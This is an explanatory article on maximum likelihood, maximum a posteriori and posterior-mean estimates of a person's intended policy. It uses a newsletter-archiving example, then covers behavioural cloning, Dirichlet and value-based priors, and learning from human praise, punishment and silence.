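# Maximum a posteriori and maximum likelihood estimates of a person's intended policy

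## Policies, histories and the three estimates

Maximum likelihood estimation and maximum a posteriori estimation are two standard ways of using data to choose one answer from a set of candidates. The candidates can be anything that affects how probable the data are, such as the bias of a coin, the mass of a planet, or the rule that a person wants an assistant to follow. That rule is the person's intended policy, and the data for estimating it are the things the person did or said. The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the policy under which the data are most probable. The maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate is the policy that is most probable given the data and the learner's earlier beliefs. The two estimates often agree, and when they differ it is usually because the data are few or the earlier beliefs are strong. In that case, a learner that uses the MLE and one that uses the MAP estimate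 will act differently even though they watched the same person.

### Policies and the people behind them

A policy is a rule that gives, for each situation, the action to take or the probability of each action. "Archive every newsletter" is a policy, and so is "archive nine newsletters in ten and delete the rest". Syed and Schapire (2012), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, treat a policy as a function from each state of the environment to a distribution over actions. A rule with no randomness is the special case where one action in each state has probability 1. The probability that policy $\pi$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$ is usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$.

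The learner works from a history, $h$, which records the situations that came up, what the person did in each, and any feedback the person gave. The intended policy is the one the person wants followed. The history does not contain this policy, only behaviour, which is an imperfect guide to it.

Some methods do not distinguish the intended policy from the one the mentor follows. Syed and Schapire define the best policy as the one that actually governs the mentor's demonstrations. If a mentor presses the wrong key one time in ten, those errors are part of the best policy, and a perfect apprentice would make them too. That policy is a reasonable target for predicting the mentor but a poor one for doing what the mentor wanted.

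Pressing the wrong key is a slip, which Norman (1981) defined in *Categorization of Action Slips* as the error of doing an action that one does not intend. To learn from someone who slips, a learner needs a model of how intentions turn into actions, and the simplest such model has one parameter. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021), a simulated person usually carries out the planned action but with a fixed probability does some other available action at random, such as dropping a block or walking a step too far. If there are only two actions, a slip always produces the opposite of the intended one. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) uses this version for players in a two-person game. A player's intended move turns into the opposite one with probability $\varepsilon$, where $0 \le \varepsilon < 1/2$. At exactly one half, an action would carry no information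 about the intention, and above one half it would be evidence that the player intended the opposite action.

### The noisily rational person

A fixed slip rate treats all mistakes alike, which seems wrong for many tasks. People confuse two nearly equal options far more often than they choose a disastrous one. The noisily rational model builds this in by making better actions exponentially more probable, while leaving some probability for every mistake:

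$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, Q(s,a))}{\sum_{b} \exp(\beta\, Q(s,b))}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is how good action $a$ is in situation $s$ by the person's own standards, including its later consequences. The sum in the denominator runs over all available actions so that the probabilities add up to 1. The rationality parameter is $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses uniformly at random, and as $\beta$ grows without limit, the probability of the best action approaches 1.

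Suppose that someone values archiving a message at 2, leaving it in the inbox at 1 and deleting it at 0. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives the three actions probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $\beta = 3$, they are about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The intended policy, "archive", is the same in both cases, but the person carries it out more reliably when $\beta = 3$.

Papers use $\beta$ in different ways. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) multiplies by $\beta$, as this report does, so a large value means a careful person. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) divides by $\beta$, so a large value means a careless person.

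When there are only two actions and the gap in value between them is constant, the noisily rational model and the fixed slip rate are equivalent. For example, a person who chooses the better action 90% of the time fits the noisily rational model with $\beta$ times the gap equal to the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. The models differ only when the gap varies from one choice to the next.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes two justifications for this formula. One is that it gives the distribution with the most entropy, meaning the least committed one, among those that match certain facts about the observed behaviour. The other treats the person as spending limited effort on finding out which option is best. But the paper also notes that other models of noisy choice are plausible, such as those in which the person picks the option that looks best after a random disturbance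 to each option's value, and it argues for richer accounts of human limits.

Errors that all run in the same direction are a more serious concern. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, object that a single fixed $\beta$ treats every departure from the person's real preferences as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases push people in predictable directions. One of their examples is a physician who sees "asthma" on the chart and then discounts later signs of heart failure. A longer history averages out random errors but not a bias like this one, because the physician repeats it in each new case. Fitting $\beta$ can still help when errors are systematic. Ghosal and colleagues fitted it to people's behavior on tasks with a known goal, and then inferred what people wanted more accurately than with a default value. This is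 a partial remedy, since a fitted $\beta$ makes the learner appropriately less sure but doesn't identify the direction of the bias.

### From a history to a probability for each policy

Given a model of slips, the learner can compute how probable the history $h$ would be if any candidate policy $\pi$ were the intended one. This probability, as a function of $\pi$, is the likelihood, $P(h \mid \pi)$. If slips on different occasions are independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor for each observed action. If the policy does not affect which situations come up, the probabilities of the situations are the same for every candidate, so the learner can leave them out.

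The likelihood of a policy is the probability of the history under that policy. It is not the probability of the policy itself, so the likelihoods of rival policies need not add up to 1.

To get to the probability of a policy, the learner needs a prior, $P(\pi)$: the probability it gave each policy before seeing the history. A prior might come from records of what earlier users wanted. It might also encode a general taste. In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies* (2019), where policies are small computer programs, the prior favours those built from fewer and simpler parts. Bayes' rule then combines the two ingredients:

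$$P(\pi \mid h) = \frac{P(h \mid \pi)\, P(\pi)}{P(h)}$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of each policy after the learner has seen the history. The denominator $P(h)$, which Hertzmann, Fleet and Brubaker (2015) call the evidence in *Estimation*, is the sum of the numerator over all candidate policies. It is the same for every policy and only scales the posterior so that it adds up to 1, so the rule is often shortened to say that the posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the prior. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) uses this form, with each policy's weight proportional to its prior weight times the product of the probabilities it gave to the actions the demonstrator chose.

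The learner can apply the rule after each action, using the last posterior as the next prior, and get the same posterior as it would from the complete history. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) starts from a uniform prior, under which all of the person's possible goals are equally likely, and updates its belief after every move.

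### Three ways to summarise the answer

A posterior over thousands of policies is an unwieldy thing to act on, so it is common to boil it down. The maximum likelihood estimate skips the prior and picks the policy with the highest likelihood:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{MLE}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \log P(h \mid \pi)$$

"Arg max" means the candidate at which the expression is largest. Mitchell (2018), in *Estimating Probabilities*, explains the intuition behind maximum likelihood, which is that we are more likely to come across a given set of data in a world where such data are highly probable. He also explains why maximizing the log-likelihood gives the same estimate. The logarithm rises whenever its argument rises, so the policy with the highest likelihood also has the highest log-likelihood. The logarithm also turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum, which is easier to handle.

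The maximum a posteriori estimate picks the policy with the highest posterior. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule and dropping the denominator, which does not depend on the policy, leaves

$$\hat\pi_{\text{MAP}} = \arg\max_{\pi} \left[ \log P(h \mid \pi) + \log P(\pi) \right]$$

The only new term is the log-prior. The less probable a policy was at the start, the better it must fit the history for the learner to choose it. A policy with a prior of zero has an infinite penalty, so the learner will never choose it, whatever the history.

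If the prior is uniform, so that $P(\pi) = c$ for every candidate, the log-prior is the constant $\log c$. Adding the same number to every candidate's score doesn't change which score is highest, so the MAP estimate and the MLE are the same policy. The two can also coincide under a very uneven prior if the history favors one policy strongly enough. Someone who uses the MLE need not believe in a uniform prior, because computing the MLE requires no prior.

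The third summary is the posterior mean, the average of all candidates with each one weighted by its posterior probability. For policies this means averaging the action probabilities:

$$\bar\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\pi} P(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

Unlike the other two estimates, the posterior mean need not be one of the candidates. It can also differ from the peak of the posterior when the candidates form a continuum. Suppose that a person wants a fixed share of newsletters deleted and never makes a mistake, and the learner wants to know the share. It could be any number from 0 to 1, so each exact value has probability zero, and the learner compares probability densities instead (how concentrated the probability is around each value). Hertzmann and colleagues work through the same problem with a coin, starting from a uniform density. After one toss that lands heads, the posterior peaks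 at a heads probability of 1, but its mean is 2/3. In general, after $H$ heads in $N$ tosses, the peak is $H/N$ and the mean is $(H+1)/(N+2)$. After 750 heads in 1,000 tosses, the two are nearly equal, at 0.75 and roughly 0.7495. Before any tosses, the posterior is flat and has no peak, but its mean is one half.

### An example: archive or delete?

An email assistant handles a user's newsletters. The user wants either all of them archived or all of them deleted. From its experience with other users, the assistant gives "archive" a prior of 0.95 and "delete" 0.05. The user follows their intended policy 90% of the time and hits the wrong button the other 10%. The assistant sees the user delete one newsletter.

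If the user's policy is "delete", the probability of the deletion the assistant saw is 0.9. If the policy is "archive", the user deleted by mistake, which has probability 0.1. The MLE is therefore "delete", whose likelihood is nine times higher. But nearly everyone wants to archive, so their slips account for a large share of deletions. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for "archive" and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "delete". Dividing each by their sum, 0.14, gives posteriors of about 0.68 and 0.32, so the MAP estimate is "archive".

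Then the user deletes a second newsletter.

| | Prior | Likelihood, one deletion | Posterior, one deletion | Likelihood, two deletions | Posterior, two deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Delete | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Favoured policy | Archive | Delete (MLE) | Archive (MAP) | Delete (MLE) | Delete (MAP) |

Two slips in a row have a probability of only 0.01, which is too low for the prior to offset. "Delete" now has a posterior of 0.81, and the estimates agree. (The likelihoods after two deletions add up to 0.82 rather than 1 because they are not probabilities of policies.) With a prior of one half for each policy, "delete" would already have been the MAP estimate after the first deletion, with a posterior of 0.9.

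After one deletion, the posterior mean is a policy of archiving about 68% of newsletters at random and deleting the other 32%, which the user does not want under either hypothesis. The posterior mean is more useful as a forecast. Allowing for slips in both directions, the chance that the user deletes the next newsletter is 0.68 × 0.1 + 0.32 × 0.9, or about 0.36.

After one deletion, the MLE is "delete" for any reliability above one half, but the MAP estimate depends more on the assumed 90%. If the assistant took the user to be right 99% of the time, one deletion would raise the posterior for "delete" to about 0.84 and reverse the MAP estimate. At 60%, it would barely move the prior, leaving "archive" at about 0.93. An assistant that overestimates its user's accuracy will therefore read too much into a slip. Ghosal and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their simulations of reward learning,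 where overestimating $\beta$ did more damage than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side when no good estimate is available.

The accuracy of the estimate also depends on slips being independent. Suppose a software update puts the delete button where the archive button used to be, and the user, out of habit, deletes five newsletters in a row. The model treats these as five independent slips, each with probability 0.1, and gives odds of about 3,100 to 1 that the user wants newsletters deleted. The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but the model's description of the user is false because all five slips have the same cause.

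The MLE and the MAP estimate each give a single word, "archive" or "delete", without showing how close the two options were. After the first deletion, the probability of "archive" falls from 0.95 to 0.68, but the MAP estimate is still "archive". Hertzmann and colleagues write that picking a single best value is, strictly speaking, not justified by Bayesian probability theory, although they add that the practice is widely used. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (Aouali, 2026) presents keeping the whole posterior as an alternative to the MLE and the MAP estimate. In the newsletter case, this means storing one extra number, the 0.32 probability of "delete". How much the assistant loses by discarding that number depends on what it does next and on whether wrongly deleting a newsletter is worse for the user than wrongly archiving one.

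## Estimating a policy from observed actions

In the newsletter example, the user had only two possible policies. A learner with less information about the person has to consider every policy, including those that mix the actions in any proportion. It then needs to know how many times the person took each action in each situation. Learning to act from such demonstrations is called imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen et al., 2018) divides the field into methods that copy the behaviour directly, called behavioural cloning, and methods that first infer the goal behind it. The most common form of behavioural cloning is maximum likelihood estimation.

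### Counting actions

Let $K(s,a)$ be the number of times the person took action $a$ in situation $s$. Leave slips aside for a moment, so that $\pi(a \mid s)$ is simply the chance that the person takes $a$. Up to a constant, the log-likelihood of a policy is then

$$\log P(h \mid \pi) = \sum_{s,a} K(s,a) \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

The sum has a separate part for each situation, so the learner can maximise one situation at a time. Within a situation the probabilities must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. Moving a tiny amount of probability $\delta$ from action $b$ to action $a$ adds about $\delta K(s,a)/\pi(a \mid s)$ to the log-likelihood and takes away about $\delta K(s,b)/\pi(b \mid s)$. At the maximum no such move can help, so the ratio of count to probability must be the same for every action the person has taken. Only one set of probabilities has this property, the share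 of times the person took each action:

$$\hat\pi_{\text{MLE}}(a \mid s) = \frac{K(s,a)}{\sum_b K(s,b)}$$

For a user who archived seven newsletters, left two in the inbox and deleted one, the maximum likelihood estimate of the policy is each action's share of the total, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). Syed and Schapire give the same formula for the maximum a posteriori estimate under a uniform prior.

These shares describe what the person does, including slips. A learner that knows the slip rate can correct for it. Suppose there are two actions, and the person means to delete a share $p$ of newsletters but slips 10% of the time. The chance of a deletion is $0.9p + 0.1(1-p)$, or $0.1 + 0.8p$. If the person deletes 28 newsletters out of 100, the MLE of $p$ is 0.225. If they delete only 8, the MLE is zero, because slips alone would produce 10 deletions on average. Most of the methods below omit this correction.

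### Too sure, or silent

Suppose the history contains two newsletters and the user archived both. With the actions in the order archive, leave, delete, the counts are (2, 0, 0) and the MLE is (1, 0, 0). According to this estimate, the user will never leave or delete a newsletter. Two observations are weak evidence for that, since someone who archives only 70% of newsletters would produce the same history 49% of the time.

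If a person takes an action with probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from $n$ observations is $(1-p)^n$. For an action the person takes one time in ten, this chance is 35% after ten observations and about 4% after thirty. Whenever the action is missing, the MLE assigns it a probability of zero.

This can do lasting harm if the learner is supposed to improve later through reinforcement learning, by trying out actions and favouring those that earn reward. It can't discover that an action is good if it never tries it. In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) prove that for some tasks, with fewer than $1/(20d)$ demonstrations, there is at least a one-half probability that every policy restricted to the actions the MLE allows does worse than the demonstrator by more than $d$. For $d = 0.001$, the threshold is 50 demonstrations. The tasks were built for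 the proof, so the theorem shows that this failure is possible but not how common it is.

In a situation that never came up, all the counts are zero and the formula gives 0/0. The log-likelihood has no term for that situation, so any choice of action probabilities there fits the history equally well, and further data from other situations will not change this. Wagenmaker and colleagues adopt the convention of giving every action the same probability.

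A learner that acts on its own can make mistakes that lead to situations missing from the demonstrations. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, gives the example of a robot whose grasp is slightly off. The robot then sees something that no demonstration contains, so a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee that it will complete the task.

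### Supervised learning as maximum likelihood

Outside small examples, situations rarely repeat exactly. A car's camera almost never records the same image twice, so a table of counts would have one observation per row and tell the learner nothing about the next image. The usual remedy is to choose a family of policies $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. A typical choice is a neural network that takes the situation as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training then searches for the parameters that minimise

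$$-\sum_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the action that the person took in situation $s_i$. This is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so the best-trained network is the maximum likelihood estimate within its family. *Physical AI* gives it as the standard objective for policies that output probabilities. Policies that output a single action, such as a steering angle, use regression losses instead. Squared error, the most familiar of these, is also maximum likelihood if the person's action equals the policy's action plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size.

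Osa and colleagues describe an early example, ALVINN, a 1988 project at Carnegie Mellon University in which a network with a single hidden layer of five units learned to map 30-by-32 images to driving actions. The network drove a vehicle across North America.

A network produces an output for every image, so the estimate is never 0/0. But its output for images unlike any in the demonstrations depends on the choice of family and the training procedure, which act as an implicit prior. The overconfidence also remains. Suppose the network can give each action any score and the counts are (2, 0, 0). The likelihood keeps rising as the score for "archive" grows, with no maximum at any finite score, so training pushes the network towards certainty until something stops it.

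How well can such a learner do? The standard worry is that errors compound. One early mistake can leave the learner in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the task, and the usual bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the task's length $H$. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this is often too pessimistic. For a demonstrator who does not randomise, and a family of policies that shares its parameters across time steps, the shortfall in reward is at most on the order of

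$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the family and $R$ is the largest total reward available. Length matters only through $R$. If reward accrues at every step, $R$ grows with $H$ and so does the bound, but linearly. If the policy has separate parameters for every step, the square comes back.

Enlarging the family from a thousand candidate policies to a million doubles $\log |\Pi|$, so the learner needs twice as many demonstrations for the same guarantee. The main assumption of Foster and colleagues is that the family contains the demonstrator's policy. A very small family therefore requires fewer demonstrations but is more likely to leave that policy out.

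### Pseudo-counts from a Dirichlet prior

An explicit prior can deal with the overconfidence directly. For a set of probabilities that add up to 1, the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. In a given situation, its density is

$$P(\pi) \propto \prod_a \pi(a \mid s)^{\alpha_a - 1}$$

with one positive number $\alpha_a$ per action. If every $\alpha_a$ is 1, the density is flat. If they are all larger than 1, policies that give some action a probability near zero have a low density.

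The likelihood is also a product of powers of the action probabilities, so multiplying it by the prior only adds the exponents. The posterior is another Dirichlet distribution, with $\alpha_a + K(s,a)$ in place of $\alpha_a$. Write $N$ for the number of observations in the situation. As long as no $\alpha_a$ is below 1, the peak and the mean are

$$\hat\pi_{\text{MAP}}(a \mid s) = \frac{K(s,a) + \alpha_a - 1}{N + \sum_b (\alpha_b - 1)} \qquad \bar\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{K(s,a) + \alpha_a}{N + \sum_b \alpha_b}$$

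With counts (2, 0, 0) and a Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) prior, the posterior is Dirichlet(4, 2, 2). Its peak is (3, 1, 1)/5, so the MAP estimate is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Its mean is (4, 2, 2)/8, or (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). For the same counts, the MLE is (1, 0, 0).

| Counts | MLE | MAP estimate | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | undefined | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) |
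| (20, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.91, 0.04, 0.04) | (0.85, 0.08, 0.08) |
| (200, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.990, 0.005, 0.005) | (0.981, 0.010, 0.010) |

The prior has the same effect as adding a few imaginary observations to the data, one of each action for the MAP estimate and two of each for the posterior mean. Once the user has archived 200 newsletters in a row, these additions hardly change either estimate.

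With a flat Dirichlet(1, 1, 1) prior, the MAP estimate for the counts (2, 0, 0) equals the MLE, (1, 0, 0), but the posterior mean is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). The MAP estimate under a Dirichlet(2, 2, 2) prior was also (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). So a learner can avoid the zeros either by changing its prior or by keeping the flat prior and reporting the posterior mean instead of the MAP estimate, and nobody could tell from the resulting policy which it had done.

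The imaginary observations can be spread unevenly. *Online Adaptation for Enhancing Imitation Learning Policies* (2024) takes them from a trained policy. In each situation, the method sets the $\alpha$ values to that policy's action probabilities multiplied by $k$, then adds counts of the expert's actions from $k$ retrieved records. Without the multiplication, the $\alpha$ values would add up to 1, and a single expert action would weigh as much as the entire trained policy.

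A prior of this kind treats each situation separately, whatever the $\alpha$ values. Observing what a user does with newsletters doesn't change the estimate for receipts, and in an unvisited situation the posterior is the same as the prior.

### A prior from a rough model of the task

Syed and Schapire designed a prior that links situations together. The learner, whom they call the apprentice, starts with a rough model of what the mentor is trying to do. The model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations, the available actions, the probability of each next situation after each action, and a reward for each situation. The value of a policy, $V(\pi)$, is the total reward that it would earn on average over the $H$ steps of the task. The prior probability of a policy rises exponentially with its value, so the log-prior rises in proportion to it, and the estimate is

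$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \left[ \sum_{s,a,t} K_t(s,a) \log \pi_t(a \mid s) + w V(\pi) \right]$$

Here $t$ is the time step, included because the mentor may act differently early and late in the task, and $w$ is the weight of the prior. With $w = 2$, a policy worth one unit more than another starts out about 7.4 times as probable. The apprentice assumes only that the mentor probably earns a fairly high reward in the model, and does not try to maximise that reward.

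The motivating case was an automated telephone agent. A reward that captures a good conversation is hard to write down because callers rarely indicate whether they are satisfied. But callers and operators both want to finish soon, and a designer can encode this by giving higher rewards to states near the end of the call, without specifying how people get there.

Syed and Schapire point out that the exponential of $wV(\pi)$ need not integrate to 1 over all policies, so their estimate is, strictly, the maximum of a "penalized likelihood". The missing constant does not affect which policy is chosen for a given $w$. But it changes with $w$, so it would matter to someone who wanted to choose the weight that makes the history most probable. Syed and Schapire offer no principled way to set $w$, advising only that it should be larger for better mentors.

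Finding the maximum is harder than counting. Writing out $V(\pi)$ naively takes a number of terms that grows exponentially with $H$. A shorter, recursive form defines the value of a situation as its own reward plus the average value of the situations that follow. But the recursion multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values, which makes the full problem non-convex. Syed and Schapire therefore optimise one time step at a time. They start from a random policy and solve for the action probabilities at one step while holding those at all other steps fixed, which is a convex problem. They then move to the next step, and cycle through the steps until the objective stops improving.

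For each situation at the current step, the solution usually has the form

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{K(s,a)}{\lambda_s - B(s,a)}$$

$B(s,a)$ is the average value of what follows action $a$, multiplied by $w$ and by the probability of being in situation $s$ at that step (and by a discount if later rewards count for less). The number $\lambda_s$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $w$ is zero, so is every $B(s,a)$, and the estimate equals the observed shares. Otherwise, actions that lead to better outcomes have a smaller denominator and get more than their share. If a mentor went left twice and right once, and $B$ is higher by 1 for going right, the estimate is about 0.59 for left and 0.41 for right, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 from counting.

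An action that the mentor never took still gets a probability of zero, unless the model rates it much higher than the actions the mentor took. With counts of (2, 0, 0), the third action gets zero probability until its $B$ exceeds that of the first by more than 2. If it exceeds it by 4 and the second action is no better than the first, the first and third actions get one half each. So, unlike Dirichlet(2, 2, 2), this prior does not reliably prevent the estimate from becoming certain after a few observations. It does provide an estimate for unvisited situations that the current policy can reach, but that estimate gives all the probability to the action that the model rates best, so it is only as good as the model.

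Evidence also carries over from one situation to another. Suppose the mentor can reach a corridor from a junction, and the history shows that once in the corridor they walk straight to the exit. This raises the value of the corridor, which raises $B$ for turning into it, so the estimate at the junction changes even if the apprentice has never seen the mentor there. Because of this coupling, the algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a point where small changes don't help. That point may be only a local peak of the posterior, so the algorithm may not return the true MAP estimate.

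### The maze experiments

Syed and Schapire tested the method on simulated mazes. Each was a 30-by-30 grid with the start in one corner and a large reward in the opposite one. Moves could be in any of the four compass directions, with a 30% risk of landing in a random neighbouring cell. Obstacles filled 15% of the cells and carried penalties about two-thirds the size of the final reward on average. The mentor followed an optimal policy. The apprentice knew where the goal was but nothing about the obstacles, so its prior favoured heading straight for the goal. Syed and Schapire measured how closely the estimated action probabilities matched the mentor's, averaged over 50 mazes.

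The value-based prior gave a better estimate than no prior at every weight tested, over a range of three orders of magnitude. It was also compared with a Dirichlet prior that put its weight on the actions that were optimal in the apprentice's model, as Price and Boutilier had proposed in 2003. At some weights, the Dirichlet prior did better than the value-based prior when there were few demonstrations, but it made the estimate worse when there were more.

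The value-based prior's advantage comes partly from how Syed and Schapire built the mazes. Every action had a "twin" with exactly the same effect, and the mentor always used one of the two. Twins have the same value, so the value-based prior does not favour either, and only the demonstrations determine how the estimate divides between them. A Dirichlet prior always favours a particular mixture, which biases the estimate if the mentor's mixture is different. Syed and Schapire added the twins because the optimal action was otherwise usually much better than any other, and they did not expect their prior to have an advantage in that case. The result therefore supports the value-based prior for tasks with many good ways of doing the same thing, but is little evidence about tasks with only one.

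Another experiment used worse mentors, with 50 policies from five mazes. The prior helped less as the value of the mentor's policy fell, but it still helped when that value was about 80% of optimal.

In a further test, the apprentice also had to learn the transition probabilities. The value-based prior did worse than no prior when there were few demonstrations, and did better only as the number grew. Syed and Schapire suspect that the apprentice was computing values from poor early estimates of the transitions. This is a drawback, because a prior should help most when data are scarce. All the mentors were computed policies, so the experiments also don't test how well the assumption of a roughly reward-seeking mentor fits people.

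### Newer work with explicit priors

Work from 2025 and 2026 has changed both the estimate the learner reports and the candidates it considers. Wagenmaker and colleagues keep a uniform prior over policies but use the posterior's mean instead of its peak, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary observation of each action. Their final policy mixes a small amount of this mean into the MLE. They prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as the MLE and gives some probability to every action the demonstrator might take.

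The posterior mean adds randomness mainly in situations with few observations. An alternative is to add the same amount of randomness everywhere, but the amount has to be very small because it also disturbs situations in which the learner has already learned what to do.

Robot actions are continuous, so we can't count how often each one occurs. Wagenmaker and colleagues instead train many predictors on resampled versions of the demonstrations and measure how much their predictions disagree. They then add noise proportional to this disagreement to the actions the policy learns to imitate.

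On 16 simulated kitchen tasks, the initial policy from the posterior version succeeded 23.5% of the time, almost the same as the 22.2% for ordinary cloning. Each policy then practised and learned to choose the best of several actions it proposed. After 2,000 practice runs, the success rates were 63.4% for the posterior version, 36.3% for ordinary cloning and 47.6% for cloning with the same noise everywhere. On a real robot arm, with ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and 100 practice runs, the posterior version succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and ordinary cloning in 5 of 20.

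Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the simulations show the same pattern. Almost all of the benefit comes after practice, when the learner uses a reward signal to identify good actions from a wider range. A learner that only imitates, without feedback on its performance, gains little from the change.

Like the 2019 work on logical program policies, *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses computer programs as the candidates instead of tables of probabilities. A language model writes many short Python programs that could explain what a person has done so far. The likelihood gives the action a program prescribes probability $1-\epsilon$ and splits the fixed slip rate $\epsilon$ equally among the other actions. With six actions and $\epsilon = 0.1$, for example, each mismatch makes a program 45 times less probable relative to one that matched the person's action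 at that step. The method predicts the next action by a vote of the programs, weighted by their posterior probabilities.

A program such as "patrol the walls clockwise" prescribes an action in every cell of every grid, so twenty observed steps can help predict actions in thousands of unvisited situations. Jha and colleagues tested this by inferring programs from a scripted agent in one grid and using them, without any update, to predict ten actions in another. Accuracy fell in the new grid but stayed above that of every rival method, including a behaviour-cloning network.

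Ten people also acted out scripts in a grid world. The programs predicted the next action about as well as 25 human judges did, and better than the cloning network. Predicting several steps ahead was much harder. The best version was right about 33% of the time, compared with at most 18% for a language model that predicted actions directly. The judges still did better than the programs on goal-directed tasks, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

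Jha and colleagues predicted as accurately with only the single most probable program, the MAP estimate, as with ten or thirty programs. But much of the prior is implicit. They prompted the language model for concise code, and any program it never generates effectively has a prior probability of zero.

That limitation may explain a weaker result in *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), which asked language models to reconstruct hidden game-playing programs from records of play. The targets were programs written by other language models, not people's policies. In one method, GPT-5 wrote five candidate programs and Bayesian inference was used to choose among them. This method's average distance from the target's actions was 0.23, where 0 is a perfect match. When GPT-5 instead wrote one program and kept revising it against new records, the distance was 0.16. If none of the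 five candidates is close to the target, weighing them correctly doesn't help much. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prior, because the Bayesian method had one round of observations and the revising method had five.

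## Estimating a policy from praise, punishment and silence

A person can only demonstrate a task that they are able to do. Someone who could never steer a robot arm can still see whether it put the cup in the right place, and can teach it by praising or punishing what it does. The history then consists of the learner's own actions and the person's reactions to them. Often the person does not react at all, and what the silence means depends on the person's habits. (People who train language models usually compare two answers instead, which largely avoids this ambiguity because they have to pick one.)

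### Reactions as evidence

Many early systems treated praise and punishment as numbers to maximise. A simple version counts praise as +1 and punishment as −1, and chooses the action with the highest average. Suppose a trainer praises the right action nine times and punishes it once by mistake, and praises a wrong action once by mistake. The right action averages 0.8 and the wrong one averages 1, so the system chooses the wrong one.

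Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues argue in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014) that feedback is better understood as communication. The trainer has a policy in mind, and each reaction is evidence of that policy. If mistaken praise and mistaken punishment are equally common, one punishment cancels one praise. After cancelling, eight praises remain for the right action and one for the wrong action.

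This approach gives up some information. In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) explain that in their model one action can be more likely than another to be the correct one, but not more correct, so the model ignores the difference between "good" and "Great!". They defend this by arguing that the strength or number of reactions may reflect a trainer's frustration rather than the quality of the action.

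### A model of when trainers stay silent

In the model of Loftin and colleagues, the intended policy names one right action for each situation. After the learner acts, the trainer judges whether the action was right, and the judgement is mistaken with probability $\varepsilon$. A trainer who judges the action right stays silent with probability $\mu_+$ and otherwise praises it. A trainer who judges it wrong stays silent with probability $\mu_-$ and otherwise punishes it. Multiplying these probabilities out gives the chance of each reaction:

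| Reaction | If the action was right | If the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu_+)$ | $\varepsilon(1-\mu_+)$ |
| Punishment | $\varepsilon(1-\mu_-)$ | $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\mu_-)$ |
| Silence | $(1-\varepsilon)\mu_+ + \varepsilon\mu_-$ | $\varepsilon\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\mu_-$ |

The two silence probabilities describe the trainer's strategy. A balanced trainer reacts to most actions, right or wrong, so both probabilities are low. A reward-focused trainer praises right actions and ignores wrong ones, so $\mu_+$ is low and $\mu_-$ is high. A punishment-focused trainer punishes wrong actions and ignores right ones, so $\mu_+$ is high and $\mu_-$ is low.

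Praise is $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ times as probable after a right action as after a wrong one, and the silence probabilities cancel out of this ratio. The same holds for punishment, with the ratio inverted. So a learner needs to know the trainer's strategy only to interpret silence. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are equal, silence is equally probable after right and wrong actions, so it carries no information.

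The learning algorithm, Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning (SABL), keeps one weight per action for each situation, and all the weights start equal. The learner takes the action with the highest weight, observes the reaction, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the probabilities in the table as likelihoods. With 12 situations and 4 actions there are about 16.8 million possible policies, but 48 weights are enough, because a reaction depends only on the right action for the current situation.

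Loftin and colleagues describe the result as a maximum likelihood estimate of the trainer's policy. This is accurate because the weights start out equal. With unequal starting weights, the same procedure would compute a MAP estimate under an informative prior.

### One silence, with and without a prior

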